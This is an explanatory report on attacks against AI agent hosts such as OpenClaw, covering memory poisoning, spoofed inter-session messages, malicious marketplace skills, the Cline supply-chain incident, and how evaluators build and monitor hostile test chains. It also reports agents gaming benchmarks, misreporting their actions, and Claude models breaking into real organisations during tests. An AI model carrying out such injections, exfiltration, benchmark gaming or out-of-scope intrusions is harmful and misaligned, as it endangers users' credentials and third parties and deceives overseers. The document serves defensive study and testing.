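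Zenity Labs sensibly withheld the hostile text, but they also gave no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack works. They say a different model would not materially change the outcome, and The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem* repeats that the attack works across models, but GPT-5.2 is the only model either account names for the attack. Walsh's failed attempts two months later suggest that the choice of model, or the changes to OpenClaw in between, can matter quite a lot.

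HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* describes a similar attack that starts from a web page instead and persists through a different instruction file, HEARTBEAT.md. Protecting SOUL.md alone would therefore not be enough.

### Text that a later session trusts

An attacker can also keep access through the agent's memory, without adding a channel or a scheduled task. The host puts the agent's long-term notes into the system prompt, and *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that the agent writes these notes itself. If the agent copies an outsider's text from a web page or email into its notes, that text can enter the system prompt alongside the operator's rules.

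*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into writing, retrieval and use. In symbols,

p = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(U | W, R),

where W means that the attacker's content enters memory, R that a later session retrieves it, and U that the agent acts on it. The vertical bar means "given that". The note doesn't have to repeat the attacker's words. Agents usually summarise what they store, so only the meaning has to survive. On a host that loads its whole memory file into every session, retrieval is automatic and the middle term is close to 1.

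*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) measured how often an attack on personal assistants that use tools succeeded at each stage. The attack put its content into memory about 98% of the time, and the agents later acted on it about 60% of the time. Most failures therefore came after the agent had stored the text, which remains a risk because a later session can still use it.

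Walsh's case shows why rejecting an attack may not end it. The agent recognised many of his emails as suspicious and did not follow their instructions, but it took notes on their contents without recording that they were suspicious. In later sessions, it treated some of that content as established fact and eventually followed instructions it would earlier have refused.

The agent had judged the emails correctly, but it stored their content without that judgement. In the later session, the agent had only a note in its own words. It could not have checked the note from the text alone, since a false statement about the user can look exactly like a true one.

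Walsh points out that the user received summaries mentioning the suspicious emails, so an attentive user might have become wary. Deleting the emails would not have helped, because the notes remained. He advises developers to mark summaries of untrusted text as untrusted and to ask the user before changing long-term memory. Asking the user is probably the stronger measure, because the user is often the only one who knows whether a note is true.

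*Your Agent, Their Asset* reports that an agent on a live OpenClaw installation refused requests at first but carried them out after its stored files were altered. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that memory attacks on two agents succeeded about 50% of the time on average, and attributes the problem to hosts that retrieve stored entries without checking where they came from.

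The problem also affects agents other than OpenClaw. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrates it on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT that let the attacker keep access and collect every later conversation. The stored rules both maintained that access and caused a new leak each time the user started a chat.

### When another session's message looked like the user's

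Text can also gain authority by moving between two running sessions. OpenClaw stored a message from one agent session to another as a user turn, so it looked the same to the receiving model as an instruction from the user.

Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the code that builds long-term memory, like the model, wrongly treated these messages as the user's words. A hostile web page could therefore cause one session to pass an instruction to a second, and the host could then store that instruction as something the user had said.

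GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and gives 2026.2.13 as the first fixed version. OpenClaw now records the origin of each such message as an outside user, another session or the host itself. The code that builds memory reads this value and leaves out messages from other sessions, regardless of their content. For owners who could not update at once, GitHub recommended restricting or disabling messages between sessions.

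Another advisory from the same day, OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), reports that in some shared installations the session tools could reach more sessions than the operator intended. Together, the two flaws would let an attacker give false user instructions to every session the tools could reach.

The recorded origin of a message identifies only its immediate sender. If a stranger's web page misleads one session into messaging another, the message is marked as coming from the first session, with no sign that the page prompted it. A host could treat all messages between sessions as untrusted, but agents that divide work among themselves need to act on some of them.

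The same kind of mistake reappeared elsewhere in OpenClaw. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125275 Trust Boundary Violation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw, published in April, in which the host presented output from background programs as trusted system events in later turns. The fix for messages between sessions had not covered this path. The entry rates the risk as low because the attacker needs local access.

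## Have attackers used such chains outside research?

Yes, but the public evidence rarely covers a whole chain. Attackers published hundreds of hostile skills for OpenClaw, and investigators have the skills but no count of victims. Somebody also used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline. That final step is certain, but some of the earlier ones are inferred.

The cases can be sorted into three grades of evidence:

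- **Confirmed malicious use:** somebody acted without permission against real systems or users. The hostile skills, the Cline release and a 2025 theft of tokens from the chat product Drift belong here.
- **Exposure without proof of use:** an attacker could have got in, but nobody has shown that one did. Most counts of OpenClaw gateways visible from the internet belong here.
- **Researchers' demonstrations:** these include the flaw chains against OpenClaw and the document attack by Zenity Labs. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, fits here too. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe it as publicly reported and patched. A crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

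### Hostile skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. In early 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills.

The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. These posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video summarisers and software updaters, and some had misspellings of ClawHub as their names. Their instructions required users to first install a helper program, which was malware.

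iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password found the same trick in a widely used skill called "Twitter".

Koi followed the download instructions to working malware, so there is little doubt that the publishers meant harm. The number of people who ran the malware is much less clear. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, which together had 14,285 downloads, or about 238 each. Some of these may have come from security scanners or from people who never followed the instructions.

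### The false finance skill

Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill that claimed to look up share prices on Yahoo Finance but had no such function. The attack went through the registry, the agent's context and the user's trust before any hostile code reached the machine.

The ClawHub package contained no program, only text that pointed to downloads elsewhere, so a scanner looking for malicious code had little to find. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a similar Yahoo Finance skill from a different account. No antivirus engine flagged that skill's package.

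OpenClaw gives a skill's text the same authority as the operator's instructions, so when a user asked for a share price, their own agent could tell them to install a helper program first. Antiy argues that even technically skilled users may not find this suspicious, because people who set up AI tools are used to installing extra components.

On Windows, the user downloaded an encrypted archive, which automated scanners could not easily inspect. On a Mac, the user copied a command from a web page, and the command fetched a script from the attacker's server. The Mac download that VirusTotal examined was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Koi, criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. Antiy adds that it shows a fake prompt for the computer's password, so the user may hand that over too.

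The decisive step was running the download, which the user did outside OpenClaw's command policy and sandbox. The summary of the study by Suwansathit and colleagues describes the malware as running entirely within the model's context, but in their detailed account the user runs the command. The detailed account is more plausible, because text in a context can't run anything by itself.

The agent may not have been necessary, since someone who read the skill's instructions on ClawHub could have followed them directly. Suwansathit and colleagues infer the agent's role from how OpenClaw loads skills and don't describe an actual victim.

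According to Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, some of the early skills contained instructions for the agent itself to download and run the malware. This could work on a host that runs commands without asking for approval. A sandbox might limit the damage in that case, but it would not protect a user who ran the program by hand.

### Skills that didn't need the user's help

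Koi found a marketplace skill called rankaj that posed as a weather tool. Its code read the file where the host kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside address in a web request. The chain didn't require the user to install anything else. According to Antiy, the file could hold settings for paid AI services such as Claude and OpenAI. Koi analysed the code but does not report whose keys it stole.

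Two other skills searched a prediction market as advertised, but their search function also contained a hidden command that gave the attacker an interactive connection to the user's machine. The attacker's server was still active when Koi checked it. A reviewer who looked only at the installation steps would have missed the command, because it ran during an ordinary search.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reports five kinds of abuse the company saw in skills, including some that changed how the agent would behave in later sessions.

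OpenClaw responded to the February discoveries by having VirusTotal scan published skills, and ClawHub also used a scanner called ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One was padded with 22 MB of meaningless characters, making it too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

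Two of the five attacked through the agent's ordinary work. The first was a financial adviser that fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and told the agent to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the skill. The second had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared wallet. The operator would then buy a new token cheaply before the agents received theirs.

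Neither scheme relied on malware. In the second, the attacker entered through a skill's text and took money through a payment the agent was authorised to make. Unit 42 describes how the scheme worked but not how much anyone lost. ClawHub removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

### Why the counts differ

| Audit | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
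| VirusTotal | 2 February | 314 | One account, among more than 3,016 skills analysed |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Packages that had ever appeared, including removed ones |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 skills |

Antiy's figure is higher than Koi's later one, even though ClawHub had grown in between. The most likely reason is that Antiy searched the marketplace's history and counted packages that ClawHub had already removed. The figures for one account, hightower6eu, also vary with the method. VirusTotal had analysed 314 of the account's skills by 2 February, while Antiy attributes 677 packages to it.

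Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but the malicious share fell from about 12% to less than 8% because the marketplace grew faster. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender, another security company, which put the share at about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks. The figures can also depend on what counts as malicious. VirusTotal distinguishes deliberately malicious skills from merely insecure ones, and an audit that combined the two would report a larger problem.

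None of these figures measures the number of attackers. Antiy traces all 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, and two of those accounts published 90% of the packages. One person could also control several accounts. Uploading the same lure under 300 names adds 300 to the count without creating a new attack, although the extra names make users more likely to find the lure by accident.

### The Cline release

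In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to read and answer new GitHub issues, which are public problem reports. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands on a temporary build machine. Rizwan (2026) acknowledges in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, that any GitHub user could give the agent hostile instructions by opening an issue.

The agent had few rights in the repository, but its job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. A cache stores files so that later jobs can reuse them. An attacker who used an issue title to get the agent to run code could replace cached files, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal the tokens that job used for publishing.

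The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this route and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. After several attempts to reach Cline, he published it in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) on 9 February. The company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, later used public archives to reconstruct the attack someone else had carried out in the meantime. With all three accounts, readers can distinguish Khan's tests from that attack.

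| Step | What Khan did | What happened on Cline's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent run code | Tested it successfully in a copy of the repository | Another account posted a hostile issue on 28 January; whether its code ran is inferred |
| Replace cached files | Described the method, which he had used on other projects | Nightly jobs failed suspiciously between 31 January and 3 February |
| Steal publishing tokens | Explained how it could happen | Somebody claimed on 10 February to have valid tokens |
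| Publish a release | Did not attempt it | Somebody published version 2.3.0 with a stolen token on 17 February |

Khan had tested the first step in a public copy of Cline's repository, so other people could see his test instructions before he disclosed the flaw. Bargury recovered the deleted issue of 28 January and concluded that its author had copied those instructions. Khan told him that the account that posted the issue was not his.

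Bargury is highly confident that the person behind this account also stole the token and published the release. The timing and the copied text make a connection likely, but Bargury writes that he could not recover the deleted files containing the attack code. Khan found signs of his own cache-attack tool in the failed nightly jobs, but he did not know whether the attacker got in through the issue-reading agent. Rizwan confirms that a third party used the token but does not identify them. The unauthorised release is therefore confirmed, and the prompt injection was probably the first step in the chain.

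Cline could have broken the chain after Khan's disclosure. Its developers tried to replace all the publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line version. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. On 11 February they told Khan that the old tokens no longer worked and that their audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit was right about the releases, but the exposed token still worked, and somebody used it six days later.

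The new version of Cline was identical to the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) estimates roughly 4,000 downloads of this version in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

The security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malware and the release did not start OpenClaw's gateway. Bargury thinks the attack is consistent with a security researcher showing off a flaw. Even if that was the motive, the person had no permission to publish the release and could have used the same token to deliver malware to Cline's users.

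### The Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft's Drift, with similar consequences but no reported prompt injection. Drift was a chat product that companies put on their websites and connected to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. It stored its customers' access tokens for those services.

Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers first got into its GitHub account and then into Drift's cloud systems, where they stole the tokens. They used the tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies, then searched that data for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords.

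The Drift attackers did not need to deceive a chatbot. An agent host stores the same kinds of tokens, so a conventional break-in could do similar damage there even if the model resisted every injection. The Drift case confirms that attackers exploit stored tokens on a large scale, but it provides no evidence about how often they steal them by manipulating an agent.

### What a count of exposed hosts shows

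Cyera gives two counts of OpenClaw servers visible from the internet, and one is almost three times the other. The counts come from search engines that contact public internet addresses and record which ones answer in a recognisable way. Their totals can differ because the engines recognise servers by different signs or keep old results for different lengths of time. One installation may also appear at several addresses, and some apparent hosts may be decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

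A response shows that strangers can reach the server. It does not show whether they can log in, whether the software has a particular flaw, or whether anybody has tried to exploit it. To estimate how many hosts attackers have compromised, an investigator would need

N × v × a,

where N is the number of distinct exposed hosts, v the share that an attacker could enter, and a the share of those that an attacker did enter. A scan gives a rough value for N. It may help with v if the server reveals its version, but a normally has to come from the machines themselves. An owner might find an unfamiliar paired device, a changed allowlist or a login from a strange address. A scanner can't look for most of these without breaking in.

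Even an exact value for this product would leave out many victims. The one-click attack and ClawJacked could both reach gateways that accepted connections only from their own machine, and internet scans don't detect those gateways. Hostile skills also work without an exposed gateway.

### How often do attackers succeed?

The skill audits establish that hostile skills were common on ClawHub in early 2026, and Unit 42's findings show that attackers kept publishing them after scanning began. The audits don't measure a particular user's chance of losing a credential, which would require knowing how many people used OpenClaw during the period and how many ran the malware or had their keys stolen.

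Victim counts and accounts of particular attacks may be incomplete because victims may not know they were attacked. A personal agent usually runs on its owner's computer, where nobody else collects its logs. The owner may not keep them, and an attacker with control of the machine can delete them. In the silent egress experiment, the user received a harmless answer in most successful thefts, so nothing in the conversation suggested a theft. When an attacker uses a stolen bearer token, the service that accepts it may record only what looks like a valid login.

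Disclosure is also selective. Koi, Antiy and Unit 42's parent company sell protection against the threats they describe, so they have reason to look for hostile skills and publicise any they find. Their files and code samples are still good evidence that the skills existed. A company whose private agent leaks a token may have to notify its customers, but it has little reason to publish the text that misled the agent. The public record could therefore exaggerate the importance of marketplace attacks and miss attacks through email and internal documents.

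Cline's case is unusually well documented because the hostile text was in a public GitHub issue. After the issue was deleted, a public archive still had a copy, which Bargury could compare with Khan's tests. If the same text had arrived in a private email, outsiders might have seen only an unauthorised release and a stolen token.

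## How do evaluators build a hostile chain to test a host?

Investigators of a real attack often have to infer some of its links from what the attacker left behind. An evaluator who builds the attack can record each link as it happens and repeat the attack with one part changed. A sensible order of work is:

1. List the host's surfaces, the assets an attacker might want, and the trust boundaries between them.
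2. Fix the attacker's starting position.
3. Choose an entry, a credential and an egress path.
4. Write down what each link needs and what it yields.
5. Plant canaries, which are harmless marked values whose movement the evaluator can trace.
6. Give each link an oracle, a check that decides from what happened in the system whether the link worked.
7. Run the test, restore the host to its starting state, and repeat.

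The evaluator also has to isolate the test from the outside world before the first run. In 2026, agents in several evaluations reached real organisations because nobody had checked that the tests were isolated.

### From an inventory to a chain

The inventory should describe the installation under test, because two copies of the same host can differ in what they expose to an attacker. For example, an owner who connects a mail account adds an entry point through incoming mail and an egress path through outgoing mail. The evaluator notes who can put text or data on each surface, where the host stores each credential, and which programs can read it.

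Places that only store data are easy to overlook. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, points out that a database row, a shared file, a queue of scheduled jobs or an environment variable can carry part of an attack from one session to the next. There is often no record of which message the stored value came from.

The evaluator should fix the attacker's starting position before seeing any results. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to add a little more access each time an attack fails, until the test assumes access that no realistic attacker would have. Pirch and colleagues, for example, began all their chat tests with an accepted peer.

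A test also needs a rule for what counts as harm. Azarafrooz's CSTM-Bench, a set of scenarios for testing detectors, gives each agent one of seven job descriptions with explicit prohibitions. For example, an agent that moves data may read approved sources and write to internal destinations but may not send anything outside. In one type of attack, the agent lists files in the first session, reads a configuration file in the second, summarises credentials in the third and sends a "report" to an outside address in the fourth. The first three steps could pass for ordinary work, but the fourth violates the prohibition on sending anything outside.

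The evaluator then writes each link's precondition and effect in terms checkable on the machine. "The attacker has the gateway token" is too vague, because it leaves open whether the attacker can also connect to the gateway. A written list of preconditions would have exposed this gap in the gateway chain that Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed.

### One complete test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an impostor on Nextcloud Talk can steal a token from a host whose old OpenClaw adapter still accepts display names. The evaluator runs the Nextcloud server, so no real users are on it. The attacker starts with an ordinary account and knows one entry on the allowlist. The token is a dummy in the right format that grants no access, and the egress path is a web request to a server the evaluator owns.

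| Link | What it needs | What it yields | Oracle | How to disable the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the sender check | An account that can take a listed user's name | A message that the host accepts | The gateway's log shows an accepted message from the test account's permanent identifier | Match permanent identifiers only |
| Steer the model | The accepted message in the context | A request to read the token file | The runtime's log shows the request | Replace the model with a script that never requests a tool |
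| Read the token | That request, and permission to open the file | The dummy token in the context | A monitor in the operating system records the host opening the file, and the token appears in the context | Remove the host's permission to read the file |
| Send the token out | The token in the context, and an open path to the server | The dummy token on the evaluator's server | The server records a request containing the token | Block traffic to the server |

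The evaluator needs several kinds of run, because running this chain once would not establish much. If the token doesn't arrive, the host may have resisted the attack, or the evaluator's server may have been off. If it does arrive, it may have travelled by a route the evaluator hadn't thought of.

| Run | What the evaluator does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment check | Sends a marked value from the host's machine to the server by hand | The server records the value |
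| Full chain | Sends the hostile message from the impostor's account | All four oracles report success if the host is vulnerable |
| Harmless control | Has the permitted user ask for a summary of another file in the same folder | The host reads that file, leaves the token file alone and sends nothing to the server |
| One link disabled, in four versions | Makes one change from the last column of the first table | The chain stops at the disabled link |
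| Start at the second link | Adds the impostor's permanent identifier to the allowlist | The remaining links work or fail without help from the sender check |
| Start at the third link | Has a script request the token file, then hands the session to the model | The file permissions and the egress path get a test even if the model would have refused to read the file |
| Start at the fourth link | Puts the dummy token in the context | Only the egress link gets a test |

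Evaluators run the chain with one link disabled to check their explanation of the attack. If the token still arrives after the host has lost permission to read the file, the agent must have found a copy elsewhere, perhaps in an environment variable, so the attack graph has a second path.

A single harmless control may be too easy a test for the oracle. CSTM-Bench separates plain harmless traffic from harmless traffic that resembles an attack. In the Nextcloud test, the second kind could be a permitted user asking the agent to send a file containing a long reference number to an approved address. An oracle that reports a theft here is flagging the request only because it looks like an attack.

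### Starting midway

On a host with a repaired sender check, the full chain stops at the first link, so the evaluator learns nothing about the other three. Another mistake in a sender check would expose those links. The evaluator can test them before that happens by starting the chain partway through.

Starting runs just after the entry can also save a lot of time. If an entry works in only 2% of runs, the evaluator would need about 3,000 full runs to observe the next link 60 times, but only 60 runs with the later start.

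A test that starts partway through the chain is fair only if the planted state resembles what the earlier link would have left. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tested pairs of agents in which one wrote a note from a hostile document and the other read it. GPT-4o-mini did not carry out the document's instruction when another GPT-4o-mini agent had written the note, but did so in every run when DeepSeek had written it. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. The evidence is tentative because there were only three runs of each pair, but an evaluator who plants the attacker's exact words could easily overstate the danger.

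Planting text can also bypass a defence that a real attacker would have to face. One of Wang's defences inspected what the agent wrote to memory. In another test, Wang placed the hostile text in memory before the session began, so the defence did not inspect it. Wang counts this as a failure to cover that surface. The same failure could occur on a real host only if an attacker can write to memory without going through the agent.

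### Watch the system, not the reply

An agent's reply is poor evidence of what the agent did. The agent may claim to have sent a file when the tool failed, or refuse a request after acting on it. In the silent egress experiment, the reply was harmless in most of the successful thefts. Wang describes an agent that sent the requested report to the right supervisor and then sent a second one to the attacker. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent had completed its task would have passed that run.

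Inspecting the machine after the run isn't enough either, because the agent may undo an effect before the run ends. Pirch and colleagues therefore recorded events as they happened, using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to open files or network connections. Each monitoring program watched one type of event and checked it against a rule, such as a list of folders where the agent may write.

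Pirch and colleagues extended their monitor beyond the agent's main process to every child process and all Docker commands on the machine. The agent does much of its work by starting other programs, which a monitor attached only to the main process would miss. When the agent asks Docker to run a program, that program descends from Docker's background service, so tracking the agent's descendants would miss it too.

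This monitor can record that the host contacted Telegram, but the contents of the message are normally encrypted by the time they reach the network. If the token leaves through a link preview, the chat service makes the final request from its own computers, where the monitor isn't running, but the receiving server can record that request. The evaluator needs the monitor's record to identify which program acted and the server's record to see what arrived.

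The agent must not be able to alter the evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, give an example from SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability. It runs its checks in a container that the submitted code can change, and it accepts whatever results come out. A nine-line file was enough to mark every check as passed, whatever the rest of the code did. The researchers recommend keeping the agent and the evaluator in separate environments and distrusting any output the agent can influence.

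By that standard, the first two oracles in the Nextcloud test are weaker than the last because they rely on the host's own logs. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep these logs in a simple file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. It would help to copy each log entry to another machine as the host writes it. A language model is also a risky oracle, because text in the transcript can mislead it just as it misled the agent.

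### Tracing canaries stage by stage

Wang tested five models in 950 runs, including 186 with documents or audio. Each hostile text contained a unique canary, made up of a fixed word and eight hexadecimal characters. Eight such characters allow 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, different values, so an accidental match is very unlikely. A logging program searched every tool call for the canary and recorded the furthest of four stages that it reached:

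- **Exposed:** the canary appeared in something a tool returned to the agent.
- **Persisted:** the agent wrote the canary to memory.
- **Relayed:** a second agent read it from there.
- **Executed:** the canary appeared in an outgoing tool call.

An evaluator who has only a final success rate can't distinguish an agent that dropped the hostile text while summarising from one that stored it and then declined to act. The second agent's host is still at risk because the stored text remains available to later sessions.

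Wang's canary marks the hostile text, so it traces the attacker's words. To test for credential theft, the evaluator needs another canary in the credential itself. An evaluator who puts different dummy values in the token file and the environment variables can also tell which copy leaked by checking which value reaches the server.

Canaries can produce false alarms. An agent might refuse the attack but quote the canary in its explanation, and a search of outgoing messages would count that as a success. Wang inspected 22 successful attacks by hand and found no such case. But the paper's results by scenario add up to 49 successful attacks when no defences were in place, so more than half may have gone unchecked. A stricter oracle would also require that the canary reached the attacker's address.

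Missed attacks are harder to rule out. An exact search fails if the agent encodes the value or splits it across several requests. The agent may also drop the canary when it summarises a page but paraphrase the instruction, so a summary without the canary may still be unsafe. Azarafrooz describes how a secret from a configuration file could be reworded as neutral prose in a weekly digest and be sent out as an attachment in a later session, with nothing to show where it came from.

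The evaluator can search for common encodings and fragments of the value. A better check for stolen credentials is to set up a fake service that accepts the dummy token. After the run, the evaluator tries to rebuild the token from whatever reached the server and log in with it. This shows whether an attacker could have used a partial leak, which could not be determined by counting the requests that arrived, as in the silent egress experiment.

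### Restoring the host between runs

A successful attack can leave behind a false memory, an extra chat channel or a scheduled task. If the next run starts on the same machine, the attacker begins partway along the chain, so the results are no longer comparable.

Pirch and colleagues installed each agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state can be saved and restored. For each run, they restored a snapshot of the clean, configured agent, started the agent, and attached the monitor. A run counted as a success if the monitor detected the target event within a time limit, and as a failure otherwise.

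They write that this guarantees that no earlier run can affect a later one, but that holds only inside the virtual machine. They sent their messages through Matrix and Telegram, which keep their own histories. The evaluator should use a fresh account or conversation for each run and clear the receiving server's records. New canary values also help, because an old value in a new run proves that the reset missed something.

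If the chain spans several sessions, the evaluator should restore the snapshot only after the last one, because the test also measures what persists between sessions.

The time limit should also allow for delayed attacks. In Wang's tests, GPT-4o-mini typically acted on the hostile text in the step after reading it. DeepSeek sometimes took up to 12 steps to act on it, finishing the user's whole task first. An evaluator who based the limit on GPT-4o-mini's behaviour would have recorded those delayed attacks as failures.

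### How many chains?

Suppose the inventory contains six entries, four credentials and five egress paths. The number of possible chains is

6 × 4 × 5 = 120.

Some combinations may be impossible on a given host, but 120 is already a lot to build and repeat. Software testers often reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of choices instead of every full combination. This works well for finding flaws that depend on two parts of the system, such as a credential that only one kind of entry can reach.

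There are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of an entry and an egress path. Each test covers only one of them, so the evaluator needs at least 30 tests. Thirty are also enough. Number the entries i from 0 to 5, the egress paths j from 0 to 4 and the credentials from 0 to 3. In the test that joins entry i to egress path j, use credential

c = (i + j) mod 4,

which is the remainder after dividing i + j by four. For any one entry, i + j runs through five consecutive numbers, which between them leave all four remainders. Every entry therefore meets every credential, and the same reasoning works for the egress paths.

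Testing two models would double the full set to 240 chains, but 30 tests could still cover every pair of choices. However, those 30 tests would leave 90 of the original 120 chains untried. If an attack works only with one combination of entry, credential and egress path, and the evaluator numbered the choices at random, the chance that the 30 tests include it is one in four. It makes sense to try every combination for the most valuable credential and cover only the pairs for the rest.

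### How many runs?

A language model can respond differently to the same text, so one failed attack is weak evidence of safety. If an attack works with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

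| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 30 | 10% | 79% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.9% |

Wang uses a different method, the Wilson interval, and gives 56% as the upper limit on the success rate when an attack fails in all three runs. Under either method, the attack could still succeed more than half the time.

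Pirch and colleagues allowed up to three trials and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. One success is enough to show that a protection can fail, but three failed trials are weak evidence that it holds, because an attack that works in 5% of runs would fail all three trials 86% of the time.

An evaluator can save runs by spending most of the repetition on the link that depends on the model, because the model's behavior varies. A sender check is ordinary code that normally gives the same result every time, so a few runs are enough. The same is true of file permissions and network rules, which the evaluator can test with a script in place of the model.

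Suppose the evaluator runs the full Nextcloud chain 60 times. In this invented example, the host accepts the message 60 times, the model requests the file 12 times, the host opens it 12 times, and the token reaches the server 9 times. The attack success rate is 9/60, or 15%. The counts for each link are more useful for repairing the host, because they show that the sender check and the file permissions stopped nothing and that the model followed the message in a fifth of the runs.

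If the full chain succeeds in 15% of runs, the evaluator also needs to repeat the runs with a disabled link. One run without a theft is little evidence that disabling the link stopped the attack, because 85% of runs with every link intact also end without a theft. The evaluator needs 19 runs, all without a theft, before the probability of that result by chance falls below 5% (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046).

Running each of 30 chains 60 times takes 1,800 runs, compared with 7,200 for all 120 chains. At five minutes a run, that is 150 hours on one machine instead of 600. If none of the 1,800 runs succeeded, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the average success rate across the 30 chains, but a single chain could still succeed in nearly 5% of its runs.

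These bounds apply only to the wording the evaluator tested. An attacker who rewrites the message after each refusal makes a different attack each time. Testing six wordings ten times each would represent such an attacker better than testing one wording 60 times, although the bound for each wording would rise to 26%.

### Can a program find the chains?

Once the evaluator has written down the links, a simple program can assemble them into an attack graph and list the paths to the goal, but it can't find links the evaluator left out.

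A program has to examine the software itself to find unlisted links. BenchJack, which Wang, Li and colleagues built, does this for AI benchmarks by directing a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps where the benchmark handles data that the tested model can influence. It then looks for eight known types of flaw, with help from conventional code-scanning tools. Finally, it builds an attack, runs it and improves it until it gets the highest score it can without doing the tasks.

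BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them. Some of the flaws were harmless alone and could be exploited only in combination. On four benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from almost all to under 10%. Those four had no fatal design flaws, so they may have been easier to repair than other benchmarks.

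BenchJack's results are evidence that automated search can find and combine flaws in evaluation software, but they support automated search of agent hosts only by analogy. BenchJack relies on a score being easy to check even when a suspected flaw is not. A canary on the evaluator's server would provide a similar check for a host. But a chain that includes a language model may fail once and work the next time, so the search program would have to retry promising chains before discarding them.

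The program would also need rules, or it might succeed by sending the canary to the server itself, without attacking the host. BenchJack has to use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model under test. The equivalent rule for a host is that the program may act only from the attacker's starting position.

### Keeping the test contained

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. These tests measured how well the models could attack, whereas in a chain test the agent is the victim. The danger is similar because in both cases an agent has tools, a network and a reason to do harm.

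In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

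Anthropic had found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs. In September, it disclosed a fourth case, from January, which was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that Anthropic did not discover the fourth case until August. By then, over half a year had passed since the agent broke into someone else's systems.

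In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It still believes that isolating the environments from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. An evaluator can therefore block internet access without first determining how the model would behave with it.

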